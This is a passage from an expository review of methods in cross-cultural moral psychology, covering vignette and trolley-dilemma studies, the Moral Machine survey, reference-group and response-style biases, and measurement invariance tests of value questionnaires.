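The wording of a question can therefore affect how much weight people appear to give intention. When asked how bad an act was, some respondents may think of the damage and others of the person who caused it. A difference between two countries could come from how people understand the question, even if they would agree about the damage and the blame.

### Distance, time and authority

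A long tradition in psychology, beginning with Turiel, holds that people distinguish moral rules from conventions. On this view, people think that harming someone without good reason is wrong everywhere and at all times, even if those in power permit it. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) tested this idea in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* by interviewing 237 adults. The participants were members of two indigenous South American groups, villagers in Fiji, Indonesia, Melanesia and Ukraine, and city dwellers in California.

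Interviewers read out seven vignettes about serious wrongs, such as theft, rape, wife-beating and bribing a witness to lie. Participants rated each act on a five-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". They then rated it again, supposing that a local authority had called it "not bad", that it had happened long ago, or that it had happened far away in another society.

People in all seven societies judged acts less harshly when they had happened long ago or far away. An authority's approval also softened judgements in four societies, and the other three showed a weaker trend in the same direction that could have been due to chance. The Ukrainian villagers' judgements softened most and the Fijian villagers' least, with the Californians in between. The acts most affected by context also differed between societies. For cheating a stranger at a market, context had one of its smallest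 effects on the Ukrainians' judgements but one of its largest on the Californians'.

Fessler and colleagues regard these results as a serious challenge to Turiel's view. They argue that earlier studies hid differences of degree because they mostly asked whether an act was acceptable or not. But they found that participants considered distant wrongs less bad, not that they considered them acceptable. Someone can believe that rape is wrong everywhere and still condemn a rape in their own village more strongly than one in another country. The results are therefore compatible with people judging such acts wrong wherever they happen, though they count against the claim that people judge them equally wrong.

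Participants might also have described what people in the other place or time would think instead of their own views. Fessler and colleagues can't exclude this, but they consider it unlikely for two reasons. First, people tend to imagine that their ancestors had higher moral standards, so participants describing their ancestors' views should have rated wrongs in the distant past at least as harshly as wrongs today. Second, the ratings should have softened by similar amounts for every act, and they did not. The second reason isn't very convincing, since someone might well believe that people in the past tolerated wife-beating but not theft.

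The fixed order of the questions is another weakness. Participants always rated the original act first, then the three contexts in the same sequence. Someone who started at "extremely bad" could only repeat that answer or give a milder one, so careless answers would have looked like softening. This may account for part of the effect, but with only 30 to 49 people per society, it is hard to tell how much.

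### The options that respondents can choose

A dilemma can also misrepresent people's views by leaving out the answer they would prefer. For *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) gave some British and American respondents a simplified version of the Moral Machine's choices. When they had to decide whether a car should save men or women, 87.7% chose women. Other respondents could also choose to treat both groups equally, and 97.9% did. The weight given to gender in the Moral Machine's results may therefore come largely from people who would prefer cars to ignore gender.

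In their reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues objected that the first two options mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally, which made it more attractive. In a second study, Bigman and Gray changed the third option to deciding whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, but large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). The wording affected the answers, but it can't explain most of the preference for equality.

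Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from sliders that users could move after the 13 dilemmas to show how much each attribute should matter. The midpoint meant equal treatment. The settings of 585,531 users mostly matched the dilemma results, including the strong preference for saving the young. Social status was the clear exception. Users tended to save people of higher status in the dilemmas, but their most common slider setting was to treat everyone equally.

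This is a rare comparison of people's general statements with their judgements of cases on the same matter. It suggests that the two can agree on most attributes but differ on one that people may be embarrassed to care about. However, each slider started at a position the program had estimated from the user's choices in the dilemmas. Users who left a slider near that position would have appeared consistent even if they had not thought about it, so the agreement may be weaker than it looks.

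### Who takes part and what they already know

Neither the Moral Machine nor the 42-country trolley study used random samples. About 20,000 people in the trolley study completed a survey about themselves. Of these, 75% were men, 75% were younger than 32 and 73% had been to college. Moral Machine users had a similar profile.

It isn't obvious how this affects comparisons between countries. Young graduates in Brazil and South Korea may have more in common than Brazilians and South Koreans in general, in which case the studies understate the variation. But an English-speaking teenager and a Pakistani engineer may visit such a website for different reasons, which could produce differences in the data that don't exist between the two populations. When Awad and colleagues reweighted the American Moral Machine sample to match census data on age, sex, income and education, the order of the preferences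 stayed almost the same. This suggests that those four characteristics didn't distort the American results much, but reweighting can't correct for characteristics that the researchers didn't measure.

Small samples cause other problems. Awad and colleagues mention a study in which Russians were less willing to endorse sacrifice than a mixed group of Americans, Canadians and Britons, but a larger study comparing Russians with Americans did not find this difference.

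Many people also know trolley problems before they take part. In Bago and colleagues' test of how force and intention combine, the trolley analysis included 9,844 people with those familiar with such dilemmas and 3,984 without them, so about 60% already knew this kind of case. People who have discussed the footbridge in a philosophy class may give the answer they settled on then. But excluding everyone familiar with the dilemmas may leave a less educated sample in some countries than in others.

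### Few cases, and words that don't translate

Researchers who use dilemmas have to draw conclusions about morality from a handful of cases. The trolley study used three. The Moral Machine generates millions of combinations, but all are variations on one kind of accident, in which the outcomes are certain and the characters have no relationship to the respondent. Neither study could show how people weigh honesty against loyalty to a friend. Trompenaars tested that conflict with three cases, and the ranking of countries changed from one case to another.

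Small differences in presentation matter too. In *Moral judgment reloaded*, Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014) revised 46 published dilemmas because earlier research had shown that a dilemma's length, style and question format influenced people's judgements. A translation that is longer or blunter than the original may therefore create a difference between countries that has nothing to do with morality.

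To reduce this risk, researchers usually have one person translate a text and another translate it back, then compare the result with the original. Awad and colleagues did this for their trolley problems in ten languages. For the Moral Machine, they also repeated their analysis with only the people who had seen the pictures without opening the written descriptions. The same three clusters emerged, so translation probably didn't create them.

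Researchers can avoid artificial cases by using everyday ones, although this doesn't guarantee good evidence. For *Iranian and American Moral Judgments for Everyday Dilemmas Are Mostly Similar*, Yazdanpanah, Soltani and colleagues (2021) translated 150 short scenarios about topics such as lying, infidelity and lending money to a struggling friend. A panel of four psychiatrists removed four that seemed implausible in Iran. Participants in Tehran then rated the remaining scenarios on 13 aspects, including harm to others, illegality and moral appropriateness.

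The study had only 25 participants, all of whom had a university-level education and worked at one of two hospitals. The researchers compared their answers with published results from an earlier American study, so they did not collect both sets of data under the same conditions.

The word "similar" in the title describes how the different aspects were related to one another, and does not imply that Iranians and Americans approved of the same acts. Using factor analysis, Yazdanpanah and colleagues found that ratings of the aspects formed nearly the same three groups as in the American study, which they call norm violation, intention and social affect. In both countries, for example, scenarios that people considered more illegal also tended to seem less morally appropriate. The analysis could have produced the same three groups even if the Iranians had judged every lie two points more harshly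 than the Americans.

One aspect, "socialness", did not fit because it was closely tied to emotion in the American data but only loosely in the Tehran data. The researchers suspect that some participants understood the Farsi word as describing a sociable person rather than a situation involving other people, even though the translation had been back-translated and checked by a second translator.

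### Hypothetical and real choices

All these studies ask what someone should do, but people may not act on their answers. Bostyn and colleagues (2018), in *Of mice, men, and trolleys*, led participants to believe that a machine was about to give five mice an electric shock and that they could redirect it to a single mouse. No mouse received a shock. Participants' answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they did. Participants were also about twice as likely to leave the single mouse alone when they only imagined the situation.

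Plunkett and Greene (2019) replied that Bostyn and colleagues had misunderstood what trolley dilemmas do best. A judgement can be worth studying even if it doesn't predict conduct, because someone who thinks a sacrifice is right but can't bring themselves to make it still has a moral view. But this defence works only for claims about what people consider right. If the gap between judgement and conduct is wider in some countries than in others, two populations' answers to a dilemma could differ much more or much less than their conduct does.

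## How comparison standards and answering habits distort ratings

Value surveys and many dilemma studies ask people to pick a point on a scale, and people in different countries may use the same scale differently. They may disagree about what deserves a high rating, or have different habits in answering questionnaires. Either difference can make two countries look more or less alike than they are, or rank them in the wrong order.

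### Rating oneself against one's compatriots

The reference-group effect arises when people rate themselves against others in their own society rather than a common standard. Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002) illustrate it with height in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (on a Likert scale, people mark how far they agree with a statement). Suppose the average man is 5 feet 8 inches tall in one country and 6 feet tall in another. A man of 5 feet 9 in the first country may feel tall, while a man of 5 feet 11 in the second may feel short. Anyone who saw only their ratings would think the first man was taller.

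The same could happen with loyalty. Someone who would hesitate to lie in court for a friend may say that a loyal person is only "a little like me" if most people in their country would lie, but may feel unusually loyal if few would.

A simple model, which is only an illustration, shows what this does to country scores. Suppose each person's rating is their own level of loyalty minus a fraction k of the average level in their society:

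rating = own level − k × society's average level

Averaging over everyone in the country gives:

country's mean rating = (1 − k) × country's true level

If k is 0, people use a common standard and the means are accurate. If k is 1, they compare themselves only with their compatriots, and every country gets the same mean. If k is 0.7, two countries with true levels of 8 and 4 get mean ratings of 2.4 and 1.2. The gap shrinks from 4 to 1.2, so the ratings understate the true difference by 70%.

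As long as k is the same everywhere and below 1, the effect shrinks differences between country means without reversing them. The height example produces a reversal only because it compares a tallish man from one country with a shortish man from the other. But the order of the means can change if people in some countries compare themselves with their neighbours more than people elsewhere do. With k at 0.8 in the first country and 0.5 in the second, the means would be 1.6 and 2.0.

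### Evidence from Japan and North America

Heine and colleagues began by gathering 76 published comparisons of East Asians' and North Americans' questionnaire scores on collectivism, which roughly means putting the goals of one's group before one's own. Many psychologists accept the "common view" that East Asians are more collectivistic, but only 42 of the comparisons fitted it, and chance alone would produce about 38.

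They then asked 14 academics who specialised in Japan, none of them psychologists, to judge 23 statements from a widely used questionnaire. These experts had spent an average of about 24 years in Japan and 26 in North America. For each statement, such as "It is important for me to maintain harmony within my group", they said whether it was more characteristic of Japanese or of North Americans. Most experts agreed with the common view on each statement, and at least 13 of the 14 did so on 16 of them. The form may have made the experts look more certain than they were, because it did not offer "no difference" as an answer, although a few gave that answer anyway.

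In the next study, Heine and colleagues varied the comparison group directly. The participants were 27 Canadians of European descent who had taught English in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada, so everyone knew both countries. They completed the questionnaire three times: in its usual form, comparing themselves with most Japanese, and comparing themselves with most North Americans. The table gives their mean scores on the 16 statements. "Independence" covers statements about being a distinct individual, and "interdependence" covers statements about harmony and duty to a group.

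| Comparison group | Independence: Canadians | Independence: Japanese | Interdependence: Canadians | Interdependence: Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | 3.79 | 2.99 | 3.21 | 2.98 |
| The other country | 3.81 | 2.81 | 2.50 | 3.24 |
| Their own country | 3.43 | 3.34 | 3.35 | 2.62 |

With no comparison group stated, the Canadians scored slightly higher on interdependence, though the difference could be due to chance. When members of each group compared themselves with the other group, the Japanese scored 0.74 higher. When they compared themselves with people from their own country, the Canadians scored 0.73 higher, perhaps because people who choose to live abroad are not typical of their country.

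The comparison group clearly affects the answers, but we can't tell from these figures how large the true difference is. Asking each group to compare itself with the other exaggerates the difference. If Anna is 10 centimetres taller than Ben, she will report +10 and he will report −10, so their answers will differ by 20. The participants may also have been repeating stereotypes about the Japanese.

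Heine and colleagues' last study avoids both problems because nobody had to compare themselves with a named group. They pooled their earlier questionnaire data and compared people of different backgrounds within each country, assuming that people in the same country use similar standards. European-Canadians scored higher than Asian-Canadians on independence (3.46 against 3.23) and lower on interdependence (3.19 against 3.34). In Japan, students who had spent time in a Western country also scored higher on independence and lower on interdependence than those who had not. But Canadians as a whole scored higher than Japanese on both scales.

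Subtracting interdependence scores from independence scores makes the pattern easier to see. The two groups in Canada were 0.38 apart on this measure and the two in Japan were 0.36 apart, but the two countries were only 0.04 apart. The reference-group effect can explain this, but a habit of agreeing with everything cannot, because it would raise both scores and leave the difference between them unchanged. However, the differences within countries were also modest, with background accounting for about 4% of the variation in both cases. Some of the Japanese students may also have been more independent before they went abroad.

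### Disagreement about the standard

These studies are much less persuasive if the common view is false. Takano and Osaka, in *An Unsupported Common View*, reviewed 15 studies comparing Japan with the United States and concluded that 14 did not support it. Takano (2024), in *Japanese Collectivism*, traces this view largely to Ruth Benedict's *The Chrysanthemum and the Sword* (1946), whose Japanese translation sold more than two million copies, and to a series of later bestsellers. He thinks most such descriptions came from casual observation and personal experience. Academics who study Japan have presumably read many of these books, so agreement among 14 such academics isn't 14 independent pieces of evidence.

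Matsumoto (2018), in *Time to rethink the common view*, accepts that Japanese society may be collectivistic in its institutions and norms even if individual Japanese people are not. The experts' view and the questionnaire results could then both be correct, because the experts would be describing the society while the questionnaires measured individuals. Matsumoto is also convinced by Takano and Osaka's argument, in a later review, that possible reference-group effects don't change their conclusion. Hamamura and Takemura (2018), in *Common view by whom?*, call that review's conclusion misguided and criticise its methodology.

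Heine and colleagues concede that experts have biases, but point out that most comparisons of this kind never check the scores against an independent standard (a test of criterion validity). They also note that answers moved closer to the experts' opinions whenever the comparison group was controlled. This is weak support in the study of people who had lived abroad, because those people could have shared the experts' stereotypes, but better support in the comparisons within countries, where the questionnaire did not prompt anyone to think about Japanese people in general.

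*What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?* offers evidence about conscientiousness that doesn't depend on experts. It compared countries' scores with behavioural and demographic predictors of the trait. The predictors correlated strongly with people's perceptions of national character, but not with how people rated themselves or others they knew. The reference-group effect would explain why neither kind of rating matched the predictors, because people presumably judge their acquaintances by local standards too. But a country's reputation for conscientiousness may itself come from visible signs like those used as predictors, which would make the strong correlation less impressive.

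### Self-rated social status and national wealth

A recent preprint, *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?*, challenges the effect with data on social status. If people judged their status only against their compatriots, average ratings should be about the same in rich and poor countries. But in three large international datasets, people in richer countries rated their status higher, and the correlation with national income per person was strong. The researchers conclude that most respondents understand labels like "middle class" the same way everywhere. The preprint's first version, which used the World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme, made this claim about respondents in general.

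This is good evidence against the extreme version of the effect, in which k is 1, but much weaker evidence that k is 0. In the model, if k were 0.7, countries with true levels of 2, 4 and 6 would have mean ratings of 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8. The ratings would correlate perfectly with the true levels despite shrinking every gap by 70%. To estimate k, researchers would need to know how large the differences in ratings should have been, and a correlation doesn't provide this. Heine and colleagues never claimed that k was 1. They think people also judge themselves by introspection, and they mention that ratings of self-esteem and life satisfaction do differ consistently between countries.

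It is unclear whether the result carries over to moral values. It might, because a question about one's place in society encourages comparison with compatriots, and if national wealth affects the answers even then, ratings that encourage such comparison less may be more accurate. But people can learn from films and the news how the rich live elsewhere, and income has a common unit, which loyalty lacks. People also learn what counts as loyal mostly from those around them. Finally, differences in national wealth are so large that they could show up in ratings even after most of the gap had disappeared, while moral differences may be too small to do so.

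Comparison standards probably also distort answers to some kinds of survey question more than others. In Schwartz's portraits and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, respondents rate how well a description fits them, and they may do this by comparing themselves with other people. Justifiability ratings should be less affected because respondents are rating acts such as divorce or bribery, not themselves.

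The effect also doesn't explain why people in most countries rank the ten basic values in a similar order. Multiplying all of a country's averages by the same number doesn't change their order or their correlation with another country's averages. If k were 1, benevolence would score no higher than power anywhere, because people would rate themselves as average on both.

### Habits that everyone shares

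The psychologist Shinobu Kitayama objects more generally to attitude surveys on the grounds that people notice what sets them apart from those around them. If everyone in a society defers to their parents, nobody there has much reason to think of themselves as deferential, so a questionnaire about deference will miss a habit that a foreigner would notice. Heine and colleagues similarly observe that living within a single culture makes that culture largely invisible.

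A questionnaire can therefore be valid within each country without being valid for comparisons between countries. In the model, if two people from the same country differ by 2 in loyalty, their ratings also differ by 2, whatever k is, because the same amount is subtracted from both. A loyalty scale could therefore predict perfectly who in each country would lie for a friend and still hide most of the difference between the countries. Tests of measurement invariance, which check whether the same attitude produces the same answers in every group, may not detect this if all the items shift together.

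This argument can be abused, because if surveys find no difference between two societies, someone can always say the difference is too familiar for people to notice. To make the argument testable, researchers need a measure that doesn't depend on how people see themselves, such as conduct or the content of laws.

### Prizing what one lacks

Heine and colleagues also discuss the deprivation account, which they take from Peng, Nisbett and Wong and which holds that people come to value what they don't have, as hungry people value food. Chinese Singaporeans were more likely than Americans to value "choosing own goals", while Americans were more likely than Chinese respondents to value "humility". Taken at face value, these ratings would suggest that free choice is more characteristic of Singapore and humility more characteristic of the United States.

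Deprivation can therefore reverse a difference, or shrink it if the lack is milder. Its influence may also last into adulthood. *Personality and Values Based Materialism* (Ahuvia and Wong, 2002) describes Inglehart's prediction that people who feel poor and insecure when they are young become more materialistic adults. Neither Peng and colleagues nor Heine and colleagues tested whether deprivation explains the odd results for choice and humility. Deprivation should matter less when people rate their own traits, since those who feel they lack a trait are unlikely to claim it.

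Whether deprivation distorts ratings depends on what the researcher wants to know. People who live under corrupt officials may care more about honesty than people who can take it for granted. If so, their high ratings are an accurate measure of how much they value honesty, but it would be a mistake to infer that they are more honest.

### Response styles and socially desirable answers

A response style is a habit of using a scale in a certain way regardless of the question. Some people tend to agree, some choose the ends of the scale, and some stay near the middle. *Rating versus ranking* (Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues, 2009) cites research that found more extreme answers in Latin American countries and more middle answers in East Asian ones.

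A tendency to agree can widen, shrink or reverse a difference between countries. Suppose the true means are 4.0 in one country and 3.5 in another. If people in the first country are more inclined to agree with survey items and this adds 0.3 to their mean, the gap grows from 0.5 to 0.8. If it adds 0.3 in the second country instead, the gap shrinks to 0.2, and if it adds 0.7 there, the order reverses. Centring corrects this but also removes sincere differences in how strongly people hold all their values.

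Extreme answering pushes ratings away from the midpoint. It inflates the difference between two countries whose average ratings fall on opposite sides of the midpoint, while middle answering shrinks it. If both averages fall on the same side, people in the country with more extreme answers will seem to hold stronger views, which can create a false difference or reverse a real one. Centring doesn't solve this, because subtracting a person's mean leaves the distances between their answers unchanged.

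People may also give answers that make them look good. Everyone wants to seem honest, so ratings of honesty may bunch near the top in every country and hide real differences. Where societies admire different things, people may exaggerate their agreement with the local ideal, which inflates the measured difference. Modesty could make the more virtuous society score lower if its people are also more reluctant to praise themselves. Heine and colleagues mention modesty as a plausible source of error but don't measure it in these studies.

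### Rating and ranking in 16 countries

Harzing and colleagues tested whether a different answer format would reduce response styles. Between 2001 and 2003, they had 1,965 undergraduates in 16 countries rate the importance of 18 job features on a five-point scale. In 2005 and 2006, they had 1,714 MBA students in the same countries rate 29 features on a seven-point scale. The MBA students also read short scenarios about problems at work and ranked the best three of seven solutions.

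In one scenario, a superior gives clients wrong information about a product, and a manager with more technical knowledge can't point this out discreetly. The solutions range from correcting the superior politely in the meeting to doing nothing, on the grounds that any action would make the superior lose face. The scenario is close to a conflict between honesty and loyalty.

The seven-point scale helped somewhat. The share of answers at the midpoint fell from 21.2% on the five-point scale to 13.2%, and countries differed less in how often people chose it. The share at the two ends fell from 28.2% to 23.2%, but it would also fall if people answered at random, from 40% to about 29%. The longer scale did little to reduce the tendency to agree, as positive answers exceeded negative ones by about 57 percentage points on both scales.

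Ranking removes these habits because everyone must name a best, second-best and third-best solution. Harzing and colleagues tested whether ranking also gave more believable results. They grouped 20 countries by their answers and compared the groups with those in GLOBE, an earlier international study of culture and management. The groups based on rankings were closer to GLOBE's. Ireland and Canada were the countries most similar to the United States in the rankings, but in the ratings Malaysia and Thailand were both more similar to it than Canada was, and Britain was much further away.

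Harzing and colleagues think that the ratings grouped countries by response style. That is plausible, but the students rated job features and ranked solutions to management problems, so the topic and level of detail changed along with the format. The rankings might have done better because the scenarios were concrete, not because students ranked the answers. Judging the results by their fit with GLOBE's groups also assumes that those groups are right, although GLOBE itself used many rating scales.

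Rankings, however, can't show whether people in one country hold a value more strongly than people in another, because someone who finds all seven solutions dreadful can rank them in the same order as someone who likes them all.

The study also tested the effect of language by randomly giving people either an English or a native-language questionnaire. Countries differed less when people answered in English. Harzing and colleagues' measure of the differences fell by 46% for the five-point ratings, 32% for the seven-point ratings and 31% for the scenarios. The reduction was statistically significant for about 70% of the rated items but only 25% of the scenario solutions. This is another reason to suspect that the English-only comparison of moral foundations in East and West understated the differences.

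### Ratings of particular cases

Many dilemma studies also use rating scales, so response styles affect them just as they affect value surveys. On Bago and colleagues' nine-point acceptability scale, for example, people can still favour the ends or the middle. Comparing ratings of two versions of a case removes the effect of a general tendency to judge harshly, but not the effect of extreme answering. If people in one country spread their answers over twice as much of the scale as people in another, every detail will seem to matter twice as much to them.

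The reference-group effect should be weaker for case judgements, because respondents rate someone else's act instead of themselves, but it may not disappear. Heine and colleagues explain that people tend to fit the ends of a scale to the range they expect. Someone who lives among violence may therefore reserve "extremely bad" for murder and rate theft more mildly than a person from a peaceful town would, even if both would want the same punishment for the thief.

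Deprivation seems less likely to distort judgements of specific cases. A person who has suffered from corrupt officials may condemn a bribe more severely, but that severity is part of their judgement of the case. The mismatch between Moral Machine users' choices and their slider settings for social status suggests that socially desirable answers remain a problem.

Choosing between two described options, as people did in the Moral Machine, avoids the problems that come from the rating scale itself. Heine and colleagues recommend such concrete choices for comparing cultures, but they warn that a specific question is narrower than a general statement.

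## Testing whether scores are comparable and calculating how much countries differ

Researchers can sometimes detect these distortions in the answers. If people in one country value loyalty more than people in another do, the difference should show in all the questions about loyalty, whereas a badly translated question should stand out from the rest. Tests of measurement invariance use this idea to judge whether country averages are comparable. Researchers calculate how much the countries differ separately, and the result depends heavily on the format of the questions.

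### A model of how people answer

The tests start from a simple model of one person's answer to one item:

answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error

The attitude is what the researcher wants to measure, such as how much the person values loyalty. The loading is how much the answer rises when the attitude rises by one unit. The intercept is the average answer of people whose attitude is zero, so it reflects how easy the item is to agree with for reasons other than the attitude. The error covers everything else, such as misreading the question.

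Take the item "It upsets me when people have no loyalty to their country", which people answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Suppose attitudes to loyalty run from 0 to 10, with an average of 5 in two countries, and the loading is 0.3 in both. In the first country the intercept is 1. In the second it is 1.6, because the translator chose a milder word for "upsets". The average answers are then:

first country: 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.5

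second country: 1.6 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.1

The second country appears to value loyalty more, although the true averages are equal. It would still score higher if its true average were only 4, since 1.6 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.8. A habit of agreeing with statements can shift intercepts in the same way.

If only one of six loyalty items has this fault, the country's overall score rises by just 0.1, and researchers can detect the problem because the other five items show no gap. But if all six intercepts are 0.6 too high, the second country's answers look the same as those of people with an average attitude of 7 and an intercept of 1, since 1 + 0.3 × 7 is also 3.1. The test can therefore miss the reference-group effect.

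Researchers distinguish levels of invariance by how much of the model is the same in every country. Configural invariance means the same items group together everywhere. It would fail if the loyalty items formed one group in France but split into patriotism and team spirit in Japan. Metric invariance means the loadings are also equal across countries. If the loading is 0.3 in one country and 0.15 in another, two people whose attitudes differ by 4 will give answers 1.2 points apart in the first country and 0.6 apart in the second. With metric invariance, researchers can compare how strongly loyalty goes together with other traits, such as religiosity, in each country. To compare averages, they need scalar invariance, which means the intercepts are equal as well.

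Researchers test this by fitting the model several times, adding these requirements one by one, and checking how much worse it fits the data. They often measure fit with the comparative fit index, which is close to 1 for a good model. Under one widely used rule, they reject a requirement if adding it lowers the index by more than 0.01.

*Measurement invariance of the moral vitalism scale across 28 cultural groups* (Rudnev, Vauclair and colleagues, 2020) applied this rule to a questionnaire about whether good and evil are real forces in the world. About 3,200 students answered it. The researchers had to drop three of the eight items, which were worded in the opposite direction, before the other five grouped together in every culture. The fit index for those five was 0.992, but it fell to 0.947 when the loadings had to be equal across groups and to 0.810 when the intercepts did too, so the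 scale clearly failed the test.

Rudnev and colleagues then tried a more lenient test, which allows loadings and intercepts to differ slightly between countries. The results partly supported comparing averages. They conclude that the scale measures the belief with the same precision in very different cultures. This conclusion seems too strong, because their estimate for Finland is more than three times as uncertain as their estimate for Indonesia.

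### Results for moral foundations and Schwartz's values

The first version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire did badly on such tests. Researchers gave a 20-item short form to students in 27 countries, mostly in the local language, and analysed the countries in three sets of nine. In every country in the first set, the five-foundation model produced at least one correlation between foundations above 1, which is impossible. Such a result usually means the model has more dimensions than the answers can support.

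The researchers then loosened the model so that an item could count towards more than one foundation. The new model ran in six of the next nine countries, but the fit index in those six was only 0.870, and it fell to 0.621 when the intercepts had to be equal. The model ran in only two of the last nine countries.

Some of the trouble may have come from the study rather than the theory. The short form has only four items per foundation, everyone saw them in the same order, and most national samples had between 200 and 400 students. But the same survey included a questionnaire about general beliefs, such as how the world works, and its structure was much more consistent across countries, so poor samples are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

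Atari and colleagues tested the second version in 19 of the 25 populations they studied. Exact scalar invariance is very hard to achieve with so many groups, so they used a lenient method called alignment. It looks for a solution in which most intercepts are nearly the same everywhere and a few differ a lot. Researchers commonly accept the country averages if no more than 25% of the intercepts are exceptions.

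With six items and 19 countries, each foundation has 114 intercepts. The share that deviated was 5.3% for care, 11.4% for proportionality, 16.7% for authority, 21.9% for equality, 24.6% for loyalty and 39.5% for purity. Only purity failed, but loyalty had 28 deviant intercepts and would have failed with one more. Argentina and Chile account for only ten of purity's 45 deviant intercepts, although Atari and colleagues attribute its failure mostly to those two countries. The item that varied most describes the body as "a temple, housing something sacred within", which may well mean different things to a Catholic and to someone with no religion.

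Alignment also assumes that most items are unbiased. If four of the six loyalty items were biased in the same direction in some country, the method could wrongly identify the other two as the biased ones.

In *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues (2026) reviewed 233 publications on measures of traits, values and beliefs. They found no instrument with full scalar invariance across cultures, and they warn against drawing conclusions about differences in averages. They rate Schwartz's 21-item portrait questionnaire as one of the better instruments because it showed metric invariance and partial scalar invariance (some but not all intercepts were equal).

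That result comes from comparing only China, Germany and Russia. The 40-item version achieved only partial metric invariance across 14 countries. Sheppard and colleagues also report that the second Moral Foundations Questionnaire has scalar invariance for every foundation except purity, but don't say how lenient the test was. Since it's easier to find three countries that answer alike than 19, these results don't show which questionnaire is better for comparing averages.

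### The dispute over failed tests

Some political scientists think failed invariance tests matter much less than this suggests. The dispute began with the self-expression values on the World Values Survey's cultural map. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, recalls that he and Hermann Dülmer tried to test these values for invariance, but the answers differed so much between countries that the models would not run.

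Christian Welzel, who helped to build the map, rejects the test. In *Non-invariance?*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023, first published in 2021) argue that a failed test doesn't prove that people in different countries understand the items differently. They say a main cause of failure is that when a country's average is near the lowest or highest answer on the scale, its people's answers can't vary much or correlate strongly.

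Suppose a survey asks people in two countries whether each of two acts is acceptable, yes or no. In both countries, everyone who accepts the more controversial act also accepts the other, so their answers are as consistent as they can be. In the first country, 40% accept the controversial act and 55% accept the other, which gives a correlation of 0.74 between the two answers. In the second country, 5% accept the controversial act and 20% accept the other, and the correlation is only 0.46. A researcher might infer that people in the second country connect the two acts differently, although the pattern of reasoning is identical.

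This shows that a failed test doesn't identify the cause of the failure. The failure may still matter, because an average close to the end of a scale hides how strongly people disapprove. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) go further in *Against the Mainstream*, describing failed invariance in general as an artefact of differing averages on such scales. But a mild word in a translation can shift an intercept even when every average is near the middle, so differing averages can't be the only cause.

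Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that the critique contains conceptual and statistical errors. One objection concerns what a value score is. On the usual view, a single attitude produces all of a person's answers, so the answers should correlate. Welzel and his co-authors treat a score as something researchers build from its parts, like an index of national development that adds up income, schooling and life expectancy. Nobody would reject such an index because schooling and income were only loosely related in some countries.

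Meuleman and colleagues object that the critics give too little theoretical reason for treating values this way and don't discuss how much harder it becomes to check whether a score is valid. The objection is strong for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire because, according to the theory behind it, distinct intuitions produce people's answers. It is weaker for self-expression, which combines happiness, trust and signing petitions, because it was never obvious that a single attitude explained all of these.

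They also dispute the argument about correlations between items. Statistical models designed for yes-or-no answers can correct for much of the effect in the example, but they can't recover differences between people who all gave the lowest answer.

Welzel prefers to judge a measure by what he calls its external linkages. In a response that Rudnev published on his website (*Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, 2016), Welzel says that measures that fail tests of internal coherence often still correlate strongly with the things they should. For example, if countries with higher self-expression scores are also more democratic, the scores probably contain real information.

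But, as with self-rated social status, a strong correlation can't show that the gaps between countries are the right size. The bias could even produce the correlation. If people with more schooling were less inclined to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out, average agreement would be lower in richer countries, where people tend to have more schooling. A scale of such statements would then correlate with wealth even if it measured only the tendency to agree.

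Whether bias could change a conclusion depends on how large it is compared with the difference between countries. Average purity scores range from 2.51 in Ireland to 4.19 in Egypt. If attitudes were the same in both countries, the intercepts of the six items would have to differ by an average of 1.68 points on a five-point scale to produce this gap, which is hard to believe even though purity failed the test. But one oddly translated item could account for the difference between France and Belgium, which is only 0.08 points.

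### The between-country share of variance

Even if two averages are comparable, the gap between them doesn't show whether country matters much compared with everything else that makes people differ. For this, researchers use the between-country share of variance, which statisticians call the intraclass correlation:

share = variance between countries / (variance between countries + variance within countries)

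If the variance of the country averages is 0.25 and the average variance among people in the same country is 2.25, differences between countries account for 0.25 / (0.25 + 2.25), or 10%, of the total variance.

Some of the variance within countries is noise, such as careless answers or a passing mood. If half of the 2.25 is noise, real differences within countries amount to 1.125 and the true share is 0.25 / (0.25 + 1.125), or about 18%. Noise therefore makes the measured share lower than the true one. Averaging six items whose errors are unrelated reduces the noise from 1.125 to about 0.19 and raises the measured share to 16%.

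The reference-group effect can matter much more, because variance depends on squared distances. If the effect shrinks the gaps between countries by 70%, as in the earlier model, the variance between them shrinks to 9% of its true size. With the figures above, that variance would fall from 0.25 to 0.0225, and the share from 10% to 1%.

Countries can differ in important ways even when country explains only a small share of the variance in answers. Suppose 60% of people approve of an act in one country and 40% approve in another country of equal size. If approval counts as 1 and disapproval as 0, the overall average is 0.5 and the total variance is 0.25. Each country's average is 0.1 away from the overall average, so the variance between countries is 0.1², or 0.01. Country therefore explains only 4% of the variance, even though most people approve in one country and most disapprove in the other.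 Knowing a person's country would help little in guessing their answer, raising the chance of being right from 50% to 60%, but knowing which country was holding a referendum on the act would help a great deal in predicting the result.

### How much countries differ in their values

In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) examined how much of the variation in values lies between countries. They used three datasets: Schwartz's original survey, with 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries; his portrait questionnaire, with 42,359 people in 19 European countries; and the World Values Survey, with 84,887 people in 62 countries. Only the last two had representative samples.

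Fischer and Schwartz found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. Values to do with autonomy, competence and close relationships were important nearly everywhere, and people broadly agreed about them. Conformity was the only type of value whose pattern suggested a shared national culture. They conclude that their results refute strong claims that culture determines people's values.

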